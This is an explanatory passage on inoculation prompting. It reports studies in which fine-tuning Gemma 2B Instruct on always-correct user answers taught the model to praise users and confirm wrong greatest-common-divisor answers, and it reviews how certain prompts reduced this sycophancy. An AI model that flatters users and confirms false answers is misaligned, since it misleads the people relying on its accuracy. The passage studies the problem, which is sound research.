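Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth. Wichers and colleagues produced it in Gemma 2B Instruct with training examples that were all correct. In each one, a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asked if this was right, and the assistant praised the user and confirmed the answer with a calculation. Because the user was always right in these examples, the model learned to confirm wrong answers too.

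Most prompts that told the model the user was right, or told it to behave as if this were true, reduced this false agreement. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the effect. Prompts that asked for praise made the model praise users less, but most of them did not stop it from confirming wrong answers, even though the two behaviours often occur together.

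A model can learn to agree with wrong answers less often without giving more right ones. Suppose a user says that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 36 is 6, when it is 12. A model that rejects 6 and proposes 8 is no longer sycophantic, but it is still wrong. Wichers and colleagues measured how often the model confirmed wrong answers, and separately how often it solved problems when the user proposed no answer. Most of the successful prompts slightly lowered the second score. Neither score measures how often the model gave the right answer after declining to agree.

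The model could not have learned to correct mistaken users from the training data, because no user in the examples made a mistake. Inoculation can keep a model from learning to agree with everyone, but a correct reply to a mistaken user has to come from what the model already knows or from other examples. Stratified inoculation can supply such examples. In the sycophancy experiment by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, users stated questionable beliefs and the clean answers did not simply endorse them. On a scale from 0 to 100, sycophancy was 27.8 before training, 47.1 after ordinary inoculation and 22.9 after stratified inoculation. However, this score measures unjustified agreement and flattery, and a model can avoid both without getting the facts right.
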